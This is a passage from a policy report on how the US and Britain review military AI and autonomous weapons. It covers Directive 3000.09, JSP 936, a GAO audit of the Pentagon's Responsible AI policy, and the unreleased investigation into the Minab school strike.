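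Article 36 requires a determination but does not mention publishing it. In its commentary, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) interprets the article as implying a duty to set up internal procedures, and adds that other parties "can ask to be informed on this point". Because this refers to the procedures, other states have no clear right to see the result for a particular weapon, and citizens have no right to ask. A duty to publish would have forced states to describe weapons still in development to their likely opponents, and few states would have accepted it.

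Most states are parties to the Protocol, but the ICRC knows of only a limited number that have set up review procedures. In the mid-2000s, only nine of the 166 states then party had identifiable formal, full-time programmes. The true number may be higher, since a state can review its weapons without telling anyone. SIPRI (2017), a peace research institute in Stockholm, published a compendium of procedures in nine countries, including the United States, Britain and Germany, to encourage other states to follow their example. The compendium relies on their governments' answers to a questionnaire. It describes how these countries organise reviews, but the descriptions do not show how many weapons the reviews have stopped.

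The United States is not a party to the Protocol and reviews weapons under its own policy. The armed services must obtain a legal review whenever they intend to buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, and the review must cover domestic and international law, especially the law of war. The Pentagon can rewrite this policy itself, unlike a treaty obligation.

### Which American weapons need senior approval

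The second American check comes from Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons that OpenAI's contract cites. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another update within 90 days (by 3 September) and yearly reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The steps below follow the 2023 text because Just Security, a law and policy journal, still described the update as pending in late July.

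The directive sets a procedure but does not ban any type of weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that, contrary to news reports, American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision made the procedure clearer without adding major new limits.

Whether a weapon needs senior approval depends first on if an operator or the weapon itself selects the target. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that an operator sends against a particular column of tanks is semi-autonomous, even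 if it steers itself. If the operator sends it to find any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group under the directive.

Autonomous weapons need senior approval unless they fall under an exemption. The exempt systems are:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they select only objects such as incoming missiles;
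- weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft, under the same two conditions;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. It calls for officials to document why a weapon is exempt, once before development and again before fielding (putting it into operational use). An auditor with access would do well to start with those documents, since calling a weapon semi-autonomous is the easiest way to avoid the senior review.

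Much of the military AI in current use needs no senior review. The Maven Smart System, for example, suggests targets and people choose among them, so it does not need the review no matter how quickly they choose. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software used throughout the kill chain as a weapon system itself, which would require a new definition.

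For a weapon that does need approval, three officials must agree before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must verify that the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and that a test plan and a preliminary legal review exist. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research and engineering official, and the three review results instead of plans. By then, the legal review must be complete, operators must have adequate training, and someone must be monitoring for changes that could cause failures. The working group that advises them consists entirely of government employees and serving officers, so nobody from outside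 the government takes part at any step.

The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get more input from the operator. Testers must also show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

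None of these requirements has a fixed pass mark. The directive directs officials to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Without any figures, an outsider cannot tell how badly a weapon would have to perform to be refused, though a single figure for every weapon would make little sense, since a mistake over open sea usually does less harm than one over a town. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" also sets no measurable standard. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term with no fixed level, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive's latest revision for leaving key terms ambiguous.

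In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four senior officials can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgent need or set an expiry date for a waiver. Human Rights Watch objected to keeping the waiver. Even with a waiver, other parts of the directive require the service to test the weapon and obtain a legal review. A weapon could therefore reach troops before any of the senior officials had judged its legal opinion or test results.

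### What Congress and the public learn

Congress has added a reporting duty in each of the last three annual defence acts, and the Congressional Research Service summarises all three.

| Defence act | What the Pentagon must tell Congress | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, section 251 | Any change to Directive 3000.09, with the reasons | Within 30 days |
| Fiscal 2025, section 1066 | A comprehensive report on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year until the end of 2029 |
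| Fiscal 2026, section 1061 | Any waiver issued under the directive | When the Pentagon issues one |

These duties are more useful together. If no waiver notice arrives, a committee cannot tell whether the Pentagon issued no waivers or failed to report one. But it can compare the notices with the annual report to find any deployed weapon that has no approval, waiver or exemption. This works only if the list of deployed weapons, which the Pentagon itself writes, is complete.

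The fiscal 2027 defence bill could go further. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would write the directive's review process into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer drop it on its own. Weapons would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would check performance, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. Congress was still debating the bill in early December, so these provisions were not yet law.

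In a letter of 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would prevent harm to civilians, allies and its own troops while it rewrote the directive in 90 days. Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, warned that weaker reviews risk friendly fire, and that an enemy might trigger accidents in weapons the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. A military has a strong interest of its own in learning whether a weapon will attack friendly forces, which is a reason to place some trust in its tests for that risk. Its interest in learning how often the weapon endangers foreign civilians is weaker, so tests of that risk need more outside scrutiny.

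The public learns much less than Congress. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) recounts that in March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". This could have been true because the Pentagon had built nothing that met the criteria, or because every weapon that met them had received a waiver. After the 2023 revision, officials disclosed even less. One told DefenseScoop that reviews under the new version had started but that the details were classified, and a spokesperson repeatedly declined to discuss any particular weapon or explain the refusal.

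The Pentagon has not published figures for approvals, refusals or waivers. Such figures would help to show whether the review ever stops a weapon, although a record of no refusals could also mean that the services abandon bad designs before asking for approval. An enemy would learn very little from a yearly total. If only one or two weapons were reviewed in a year, the total might reveal that a secret programme exists, but the Pentagon could avoid this by publishing figures for several years at once.

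### How Britain handles test evidence

Britain's rules explain more fully how test results should support a decision. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) applies to AI throughout the ministry, including personnel software, software that recognises objects in surveillance footage, and tools that suggest courses of action to commanders. It therefore covers many systems that Directive 3000.09 does not.

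JSP 936 accepts that engineers often cannot explain why a learned model made a particular decision, so it relies heavily on testing. Developers must keep three separate sets of data: one to train the model, one to check its progress, and one for a separate team to verify the result. The sets must be separate because a model that does well on examples it has already seen may do badly on new ones. Tests must cover the whole range of conditions in which the military intends to use the system, including the edges of that range, and must show that the system behaves safely outside it.

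The document also calls for evidence to support arguments that the testing was sufficient. Engineers call a full set of such arguments an assurance case. It ties each claim about a system to the evidence for it, and JSP 936 uses the related term "safety case" for the part that deals with safety. An assurance case is easier to criticise than a pile of test reports because a reader can see which tests support each claim and which claims are untested. But the people who write it usually want the system approved. They may collect favourable results and leave a doubtful assumption unstated, and a neat structure can make the omission harder to notice.

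In Britain, the "risk owner", the official who answers for a system's risks, must therefore judge whether the evidence is good enough. JSP 936 sets no scale for this judgement and requires only that confidence in the system match how much people rely on it. Riskier systems need approval at a more senior level, in some cases by ministers, and AI that helps to apply force gets special attention. Large projects should also have an independent ethics check, although JSP 936 does not require the checker to come from outside the ministry. Each major branch sends the ministry's second most senior civil servant an annual statement of ethical assurance, which must be based on auditable evidence.

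The ministry says these steps provide assurance to ministers "and thereby to Parliament". But Parliament hears from a minister, who relies on officials, who rely on the risk owner's view of the tests. The evidence itself may never leave the project. The risk owner has reason to judge it carefully, because they will answer for a failure, but may also be under pressure to deliver the system on time. The American procedure gives the decision to officials further from the project team, who have less time to study each weapon and, like the risk owner, work for the institution that wants it.

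### An invented target-recognition system

A hypothetical munition circles over an area for an hour, searches for mobile missile launchers and attacks any it finds. The operator chooses the area and the type of target, but not the individual launcher, so the munition is autonomous and needs senior approval under Directive 3000.09. The figures in this example are invented.

The main claim in its assurance case is that the munition can attack launchers without undue risk to civilians. Four smaller claims support it: that the software tells launchers from civilian trucks, that the munition stays inside its area, that an operator can call it off, and that the tests resemble real use. For the first claim, the army allows the software to mistake at most one in every 1,000 civilian trucks it examines for a launcher.

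Testers show the software 3,300 trucks, 3,000 in open country and 300 in towns. It mistakes three for launchers, an error rate of 0.09%, just under the limit of 0.1%. But all three mistakes happen in towns, where the error rate is 1%, ten times the limit. The evidence for open country is good. If the true error rate there were 0.1%, there would be only about a 5% chance of the software making no mistakes on 3,000 trucks. This assumes the 3,000 tests are independent, so thousands of images of the same 20 trucks on one sunny afternoon would be much weaker evidence.

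A careful risk owner would approve the munition for open country and refuse it for towns. The army could then publish a summary and keep the rest secret.

| Subject | What a public summary could state | What would help an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| The review | That it took place, when, and whether anyone waived part of it | Design details of the sensor and software |
| The rule | The law and policy applied, and the limit on mistaking civilian trucks | How certain the software must be before it attacks |
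| Conditions of use | Open country only, with an operator able to call off the attack | Weather or camouflage in which it misses launchers |
| The tests | How many trucks, and whether a separate team ran the tests | Error rates by terrain and countermeasure |
| Approval | The offices that signed | Faults the officials accepted, and the plan to fix them |

Some of the secret column has to stay secret. If the munition finds 95% of launchers in the open but only 40% of those under a certain type of netting, an enemy who learns this will buy the netting. The overall error rate of 0.09% would be much safer to publish, because an enemy could not use it to choose where to hide. But publishing it would mislead the public, because it does not show the failure in towns. Because an average depends on the mix of tests, a developer can improve it by adding easy cases.

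Publishing the conditions of use can also help an enemy, who could park launchers in towns after learning that the munition may not attack there. This drawback may be acceptable here, because the enemy could probably guess the restriction anyway, and the public would gain something it can check, unlike a statement that the weapon "passed a rigorous review." If reporters later found pieces of the munition in a bombed market, anyone could see that the army had used it outside the published conditions or that it had strayed.

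The assurance case would stay secret. JSP 936 requires a model developed with classified data to be classified at least as highly as that data, so an outside laboratory would need clearances before the army could give it the software to repeat the tests.

### Weapons that change after the review

A review before use describes the weapon as it was when it was tested. AI software may change every few weeks, and commanders may find uses for it that the reviewers never considered. Article 36 (2016), a campaign group named after the treaty provision, argued that national reviews are not enough to address the concerns about autonomous weapons. The objection is correct for any review done only once. A judge on the appeals court in Anthropic's case raised the same problem, doubting that assurances about today's model are a good guide to its successor.

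Existing rules already call for repeated review in some circumstances. According to The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*, the ICRC treats the Article 36 duty as continuing, so a change that affects how a weapon is used requires a new review. Under Directive 3000.09, software changes made after the first operational tests require further testing to show that they have not weakened critical safety features. The weapon needs new senior approval if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. Moving the invented munition from open country to towns would probably need new approval, even if its software had not changed.

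The directive does not set a measure for "substantially". A service that wants an update quickly has a reason to call it minor. The service can ask the Pentagon's working group for advice, but the directive does not require it to.

JSP 936 is more specific about updates. When developers retrain a model, they must test its old abilities as well as its new ones, because retraining can make a model worse at tasks it used to do well. In the invented case, engineers might retrain the software to recognise a new type of launcher. They would then test it on all 3,300 trucks again. If the software now made nine mistakes among the 3,000 in open country, a rate of 0.3%, the update would have broken the limit and the army should not install it, however well it found the new launchers. The British rules also require the ministry to monitor the system's performance and surroundings during use, and to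 withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds. The Senate's proposed repository of failures and near misses would give American reviewers similar information from the field.

Three senior officials do not have time to fully review a new version of a weapon each month, and a slow review can leave a known fault in place while troops are using the weapon. The directive also calls for weapons that engineers can reprogram quickly. The officials could instead approve a range of changes in advance, along with the tests that each change must pass. Updates within that range would need only the tests, and any others would need a new review. Each approval could also expire after a fixed period, so that small changes did not build up indefinitely without a full review. The annual review that Trump ordered would not serve this purpose, because it applies to the policy and not to individual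 weapons.

All of this depends on programme offices following the procedure. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a congressional audit in which officials acknowledged that AI projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines.

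## The congressional audit of the Pentagon's responsible AI policy

The audit that NPR described came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress and is independent of the Pentagon. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 as report GAO-27-107837, examines how far the Pentagon has carried out its "Responsible AI" policy. The auditors asked ten parts of the military about one AI project each, and some of the answers reflected poorly on the military.

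### GAO's powers and their limits

GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* describes the office as the "audit, evaluation, and investigative arm of Congress". Its head, the comptroller general, serves a 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. Orice Williams Brown was acting comptroller general in April 2026, according to Brown's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Congress decides much of what GAO studies, and the Senate asked for this audit in a report accompanying its defence bill for fiscal 2025.

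The section of the U.S. Code headed *Availability of information and inspection of records* authorises the comptroller general to obtain whatever agency records the job requires, and to sue for them if necessary. If an agency withholds records, the comptroller general can send its head a written request, and the head has 20 days to respond.

GAO has less power over intelligence records. The Federation of American Scientists, which tracks government secrecy, quotes a 2009 Pentagon instruction in *DoD Should Not "Categorically" Deny GAO Access to Intelligence*. Under the instruction, the comptroller general "may be prevented from compelling access" to foreign intelligence, but officials should not refuse access categorically and may share the intelligence with GAO staff who have a need to know. About 1,000 GAO analysts held top secret clearances at the time, so a shortage of clearances was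 probably not the main obstacle. Congress later ordered a review of whether the Pentagon handles GAO's requests lawfully, which led to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025).

When GAO's findings include secrets, it can write a restricted report for people allowed to read it and a second version for the public. For an earlier report on military AI, *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), GAO issued the sensitive version in February 2022 and a public one in March that left out the information the Pentagon had deemed sensitive. The Pentagon therefore helped decide what the public could read about its own audit. GAO also publishes the titles of its restricted reports, and a title can contain a finding. For example, an April 2022 title on its *Restricted Reports* list includes the finding that the State Department and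 the Pentagon "Need Better Information on Civilian Impacts" of American military support to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. GAO released a public version under the same title that June.

GAO cannot order the Pentagon to change anything. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the comptroller general, who heads GAO, may not exercise executive power because Congress can remove that officer. GAO therefore makes recommendations and publishes whether agencies have followed them. GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* explains that if an agency does not follow them, GAO can ask Congress to step in by passing a law, holding hearings or using its control of the budget.

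### What the Pentagon had promised

In February 2020 the secretary of defence adopted five ethical principles for AI:

- Responsible: people exercise appropriate judgement and remain answerable for the system.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: staff understand the technology, and its methods, data and documentation are open to audit.
- Reliable: each system has well-defined uses and undergoes testing throughout its life.
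- Governable: people can switch off a system that behaves in ways they did not intend.

An auditor could measure little against these sentences alone. "Appropriate" judgement has no fixed level, here or in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. In May 2021 the deputy secretary added six "tenets" that describe what the organisation has to get right: governance, the trust of the troops who use AI, the management of AI products from design to use, the validation of requirements, cooperation with outside partners, and the workforce. Requirements are written statements of what a system must do. Contractors build to them and testers test against them, so a principle that is never written into a requirement may have little effect on the finished product.

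The 2022 plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, broke the tenets into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned each to an office. The Pentagon's central AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, was to write guidance and policy. The components (the armed services, defence agencies and commands) were to do most of the work, starting by appointing someone to lead it. Auditors could count these tasks, although finishing one might only require writing a memo.

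The Pentagon presented all this as a way to adopt AI faster, reasoning that troops will use a system sooner if they trust it. GAO accepts that reasoning and opens its report by warning that the military must develop AI responsibly so that troops can adopt it "quickly and confidently".

### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 changed the emphasis of "Responsible AI". Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", it rejects models with ideological "tuning" and calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). According to GAO, the strategy "clarified" that Responsible AI is to use such models. A supplier's ban on a lawful but risky use, which an ethics officer might have welcomed in 2022, therefore became a defect under Responsible AI. The same paragraph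 of the memo contains the order to put "any lawful use" into contracts, which led to the dispute with Anthropic.

The public text of the strategy neither repeals nor mentions the 2020 principles. But it orders the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo, whose priorities are quite different. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The AI office must measure how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects their missions. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute, and the memo lists testing and certification among the areas where the Pentagon must remove "blockers".

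The Pentagon's argument for this is that rules written for equipment that takes ten years to build can keep useful software away from troops for months, and that delay can also lead to deaths. But changing the rules makes an auditor's job harder, because an audit compares what people did with what a rule required. Suppose an office must check a target-recognition model's output every month and misses half the checks. An auditor would report a breach. If the office changes the rule to one check a year, the same conduct passes and the office's record improves.

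Rules have to change as technology changes, but auditors can still judge conduct by the rule in force at the time if the Pentagon dates each version and keeps every waiver on file. The strategy does not require the new board to report its waivers to Congress or publish them. Congress has required reports on waivers only for the autonomous weapons directive.

GAO's own audit had this problem. GAO surveyed the components about the 2021 tenets in the summer of 2025, and Hegseth issued the new strategy five months later. The survey answers therefore measure progress on a policy that the AI office now has orders to revise.

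### Ten cases out of 378

A "use case" is a specific situation in which the military employs AI. GAO's example is Maven. Officials at the AI office told GAO that the Pentagon had reported 378 use cases as of February 2026. They were still collecting information and thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. GAO found in 2022 that the Pentagon's first AI inventory left out classified activities, and officials said later phases would include them.

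GAO's audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026 and included a survey of ten Pentagon components. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the five armed services, the commands for special operations and cyber operations, and three agencies that handle military intelligence, geospatial intelligence and threat reduction. Each component answered questions about one AI use case between 12 June and 14 August 2025, and GAO's case summaries reflect information up to March 2026. The cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which is software that carries out a series of steps with little supervision.

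| Subject | What the ten components reported |
|---|---|
| Requirements for the system that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four said there were none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Oversight bodies set out in guidance | Nine had established them or begun to |
| Oversight activities set out in guidance | Seven had taken steps |

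Nine components had at least begun to set up an oversight body, but only six had identified risks in the system they described. A headquarters can create a committee by issuing a memo, but to identify risks, someone has to study how the system might fail.

In the survey, the Marine Corps reported that the Pentagon's Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where outsiders are least able to check. The Air Force complained that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Anthropic had the opposite problem, since it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

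### The central office

GAO also found that the council meant to coordinate the policy, the Responsible AI Working Council, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Components use the council to compare problems and practices. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four components told GAO that they had run into problems in those months that collaboration might have eased. The Air Force, for example, had difficulty getting information about other components' practices while building its own governance structure. The council has since resumed meeting, but it still has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warns that it could lapse again.

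A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for the AI office's Responsible AI Division, including one for an AI ethicist. Three were occupied in February 2026, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was reorganising. The vacancies may matter less than they appear to, because the components do much of the work with their own staff. But the division is also responsible for testing methods and monitoring, as well as for removing regulatory barriers to AI. With three people, it may have to choose between these two roles, and the January strategy strongly favours removing barriers.

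The reorganisation began in August 2025, when the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, moved the AI office from his direct supervision to that of the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the move "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran the office's predecessor, thought troops would conclude that its work "isn't a priority". But Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change lets it move much more quickly. Both could be right if the office now delivers AI faster but has less influence over how others use it.

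In April 2026, the AI office's own records showed that 29 of the 64 lines of effort were incomplete. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compares this with the Pentagon's published goals, which were to complete 56% by the end of fiscal 2024, 76% a year later and 84% by the end of fiscal 2026. The Pentagon had completed 35, or about 55%, so it was still just short of the first goal a year and a half after the deadline. The office also had no measure of whether Responsible AI was working, so it could report how many tasks were complete but not whether any system had become more trustworthy.

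GAO recommended that the AI office give the council a charter and deal with its staffing needs. The Pentagon replied in an email that it agreed with both recommendations. GAO lists both as open and has set no completion date.

### How much the audit establishes

The findings about the central office are strong evidence because they come from the Pentagon's own records and from officials who had nothing to gain by admitting that a council had stopped meeting or that seven posts were empty. They make it hard to accept a general assurance that the Pentagon has put its Responsible AI policy into effect.

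The survey results call for more caution because the components described themselves. An admission that no requirements match the tenets is more credible than a favourable answer, since a component that wanted to look good would not have volunteered it. The seven components that expected continuous monitoring may well be right, but their answers remain unverified until someone checks the monitoring logs.

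GAO cautions that its ten cases cannot show how common these problems are across the department. Ten would be too few even if GAO had drawn them at random from the inventory of 378. If three cases in a random sample of ten lacked a clear monitoring plan, the true share across the inventory could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval). Even that range does not apply here, because GAO's sample was not random. The audit therefore does not support a claim that 40% of Pentagon AI has no responsible-use requirements.

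A requirement can also be missing without any misuse of AI. A project team might test a model thoroughly under ordinary safety rules without connecting those rules to the Responsible AI tenets, or the project might be too new to have detailed requirements. GAO studied guidance, staffing and oversight arrangements. An auditor would need the records of a particular strike or search to learn whether anyone broke a rule in it.

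The audit's findings were unfavourable in several respects, which gives some weight to the favourable ones, such as the finding that nine components had set up oversight bodies in guidance or begun to. The evidence would be much stronger if GAO ran a second survey with the same questions, chose the cases at random and checked each answer against project files. GAO has staff with the necessary clearances, though it might have trouble getting the intelligence agencies' files.

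### What happened to GAO's earlier recommendations

The Pentagon also agreed with all seven recommendations in GAO's 2022 report on AI strategy and planning. GAO now counts six as implemented, which is a respectable record, though the work was mostly writing documents. For example, GAO had asked for AI performance indicators, and it closed that recommendation after the Pentagon published a process for developing and assessing them. GAO had also asked for a plan to bring users onto the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for building AI. The Pentagon later stopped supporting the platform and adopted alternatives, and GAO closed the recommendation because of those alternatives. Both outcomes may have been sensible, but the status "Closed – Implemented" doesn't show that the Pentagon had dropped the platform.

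The seventh recommendation was to define who is responsible for what when components work together on AI. In September 2024, officials expected to publish a charter for the AI office the next month, followed by a directive on the components' roles. The charter came out that November, but the directive did not. Because the office moved in 2025, the charter had to be rewritten, and officials now expect to finish in April 2027, five years after GAO made the recommendation. The lapsed council had a similar lack of defined roles.

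Three more recommendations come from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce. The Pentagon only partly agreed at first but later promised to act. GAO lists one recommendation as partially addressed and two as open, and the Pentagon aims to complete one of those two by the end of March 2027. In its October 2026 report, GAO suggests that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out the outstanding recommendations on collaboration and the workforce. Because these earlier recommendations remain unfinished, the Pentagon's emailed agreement does little to show when the council will get its charter.

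### The inspector general and the test office

Two offices inside the Pentagon also check its work. The inspector general audits programmes, investigates waste, fraud and abuse, and reports to both the secretary and Congress. Because the office is inside the department, it can generally get access to secret files more easily, but it is also more vulnerable to pressure. By law, the secretary can stop an inquiry that involves operational plans or intelligence if national security requires it, but Congress must be told.

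The DoD Office of Inspector General published an evaluation of the AI office in November 2024 and found that the office's work on strategy and policy was overdue. The evaluation covered only those two subjects, and the inspector general's office left open whether it would later examine how the AI office buys and develops AI. Like GAO's audit, the evaluation was mostly about whether rules and plans existed.

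Two months after Inspector General Robert Storch announced that evaluation, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general at once, including Storch. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful because Trump had not given Congress the required 30 days' notice and reasons, but declined to reinstate them. Storch's former office has continued to publish critical work, including a 2026 report on civilian harm. But its next head will know that a president can remove an inspector general without notice and that a court may not reverse the removal.

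The second office belongs to the director of operational test and evaluation, a post that Congress created in 1983 because the services had been judging their own weapons. The director oversees tests in realistic combat conditions and reports the results to Congress every year. These tests can provide evidence about AI that GAO's survey could not, such as how often a model misidentifies a vehicle when soldiers use it in bad weather. Much of the detail is classified, but cleared members of Congress and their staff can read it.

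On 28 May 2025 Hegseth cut the test office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work. The later budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds and shrink it further. With fewer people, the office can send observers to fewer tests and has to accept more of the services' own results. Its workload is also likely to grow, because the January strategy calls for the Pentagon to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release.

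## The withheld investigation of the Minab school strike

GAO studied the Pentagon's policies and offices rather than individual strikes, but military investigators have examined one strike in detail. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike on a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The investigators' report reached US Central Command, which is directing the war, in April. The Pentagon had not released any findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Most of what the public knows comes from reporters' unnamed sources and from researchers who studied the site remotely.

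### The strike and the dead

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. The building had once been part of the base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, and images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The base was a lawful target, as Just Security notes, so the dispute is about the school building.

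The fullest account of the morning is the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. When the news reached Minab, teachers phoned parents and asked them to collect their children early. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two younger relatives, who said their father was on his way. He heard the explosions ten minutes later. The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound and collapsed the school. AP could not establish how many munitions struck the school.

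The death toll depends on the source. The most careful count comes from Airwars, a London group that documents civilian deaths in war.

| Source | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors at the local hospital, first evening | At least 108 | Not known |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian officials | More than 175 | Not known |
| Airwars | 157 identified, 168 at most | 123 |

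The number 168 has become a symbol in Iran, where the national football team wore it on golden pins. News reports disagree about whether it is the total number of people killed, as AP reports from state media, or only the number of children, as CNN reports, with another 14 adults killed. Airwars' work fits a total of 168 much better.

### What officials have said

Within a week, the military's first damage assessments indicated that the United States was responsible for the strike, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July CNN report. Reuters reported the initial finding on 5 March. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named.

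KTNV reports that President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was not certain and would accept the Pentagon's results. He also suggested that the missile, a Tomahawk, could have come from someone else because other countries buy them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that only a handful of American allies have Tomahawks, and that neither Iran nor Israel does. On 24 June he said, "I don't think it was us". In July he said that old intelligence or an American mistake might be to blame, but doubted that there could be a conclusive report. He also suggested, without evidence, that images of missile fragments at the school might be AI-generated.

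Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that the Pentagon does not deliberately target schools and that it would release the report "when the appropriate time is right". Admiral Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress in May that the inquiry was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. In July, a Pentagon official said only that the investigation was ongoing (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

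### What is known about AI's part

Reporters have described errors that began years before the war. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of potential targets, and an agency or command is responsible for keeping each entry current. In 2019 an analyst noted that the Minab site seemed to have become a school, but recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the targeting database, according to press accounts cited in a letter from 25 senators published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). Others reviewed the site several more times without correcting the entry. The DIA's coding still labelled the school a military target when the agency passed it to Central Command, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. CNN's sources said that the databases carried warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date, and that senior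 commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency".

All of this could have happened without AI. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to a common human mistake. But in September, a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in the unreleased inquiry found that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts. Erfan (2026) relays these findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the headline goes further than the findings by naming only AI, one of the four factors.

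The March and September accounts may both be right, because software could have contributed to the strike without inventing the target. If planners assumed that a system had already checked its data, they may not have had an analyst take an hour to check a recent image, which would have shown the fence. The September account came later and from people closer to the inquiry, which is a reason to give it more weight, but the public cannot check either account.

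The military did use AI heavily that day. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System drew on more than 150 data feeds to produce over 1,000 strike options. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, although many teams work at once and planners had weeks to prepare. The public does not know whether Maven proposed the school as a target, raised its priority, or only displayed a target that people had already chosen.

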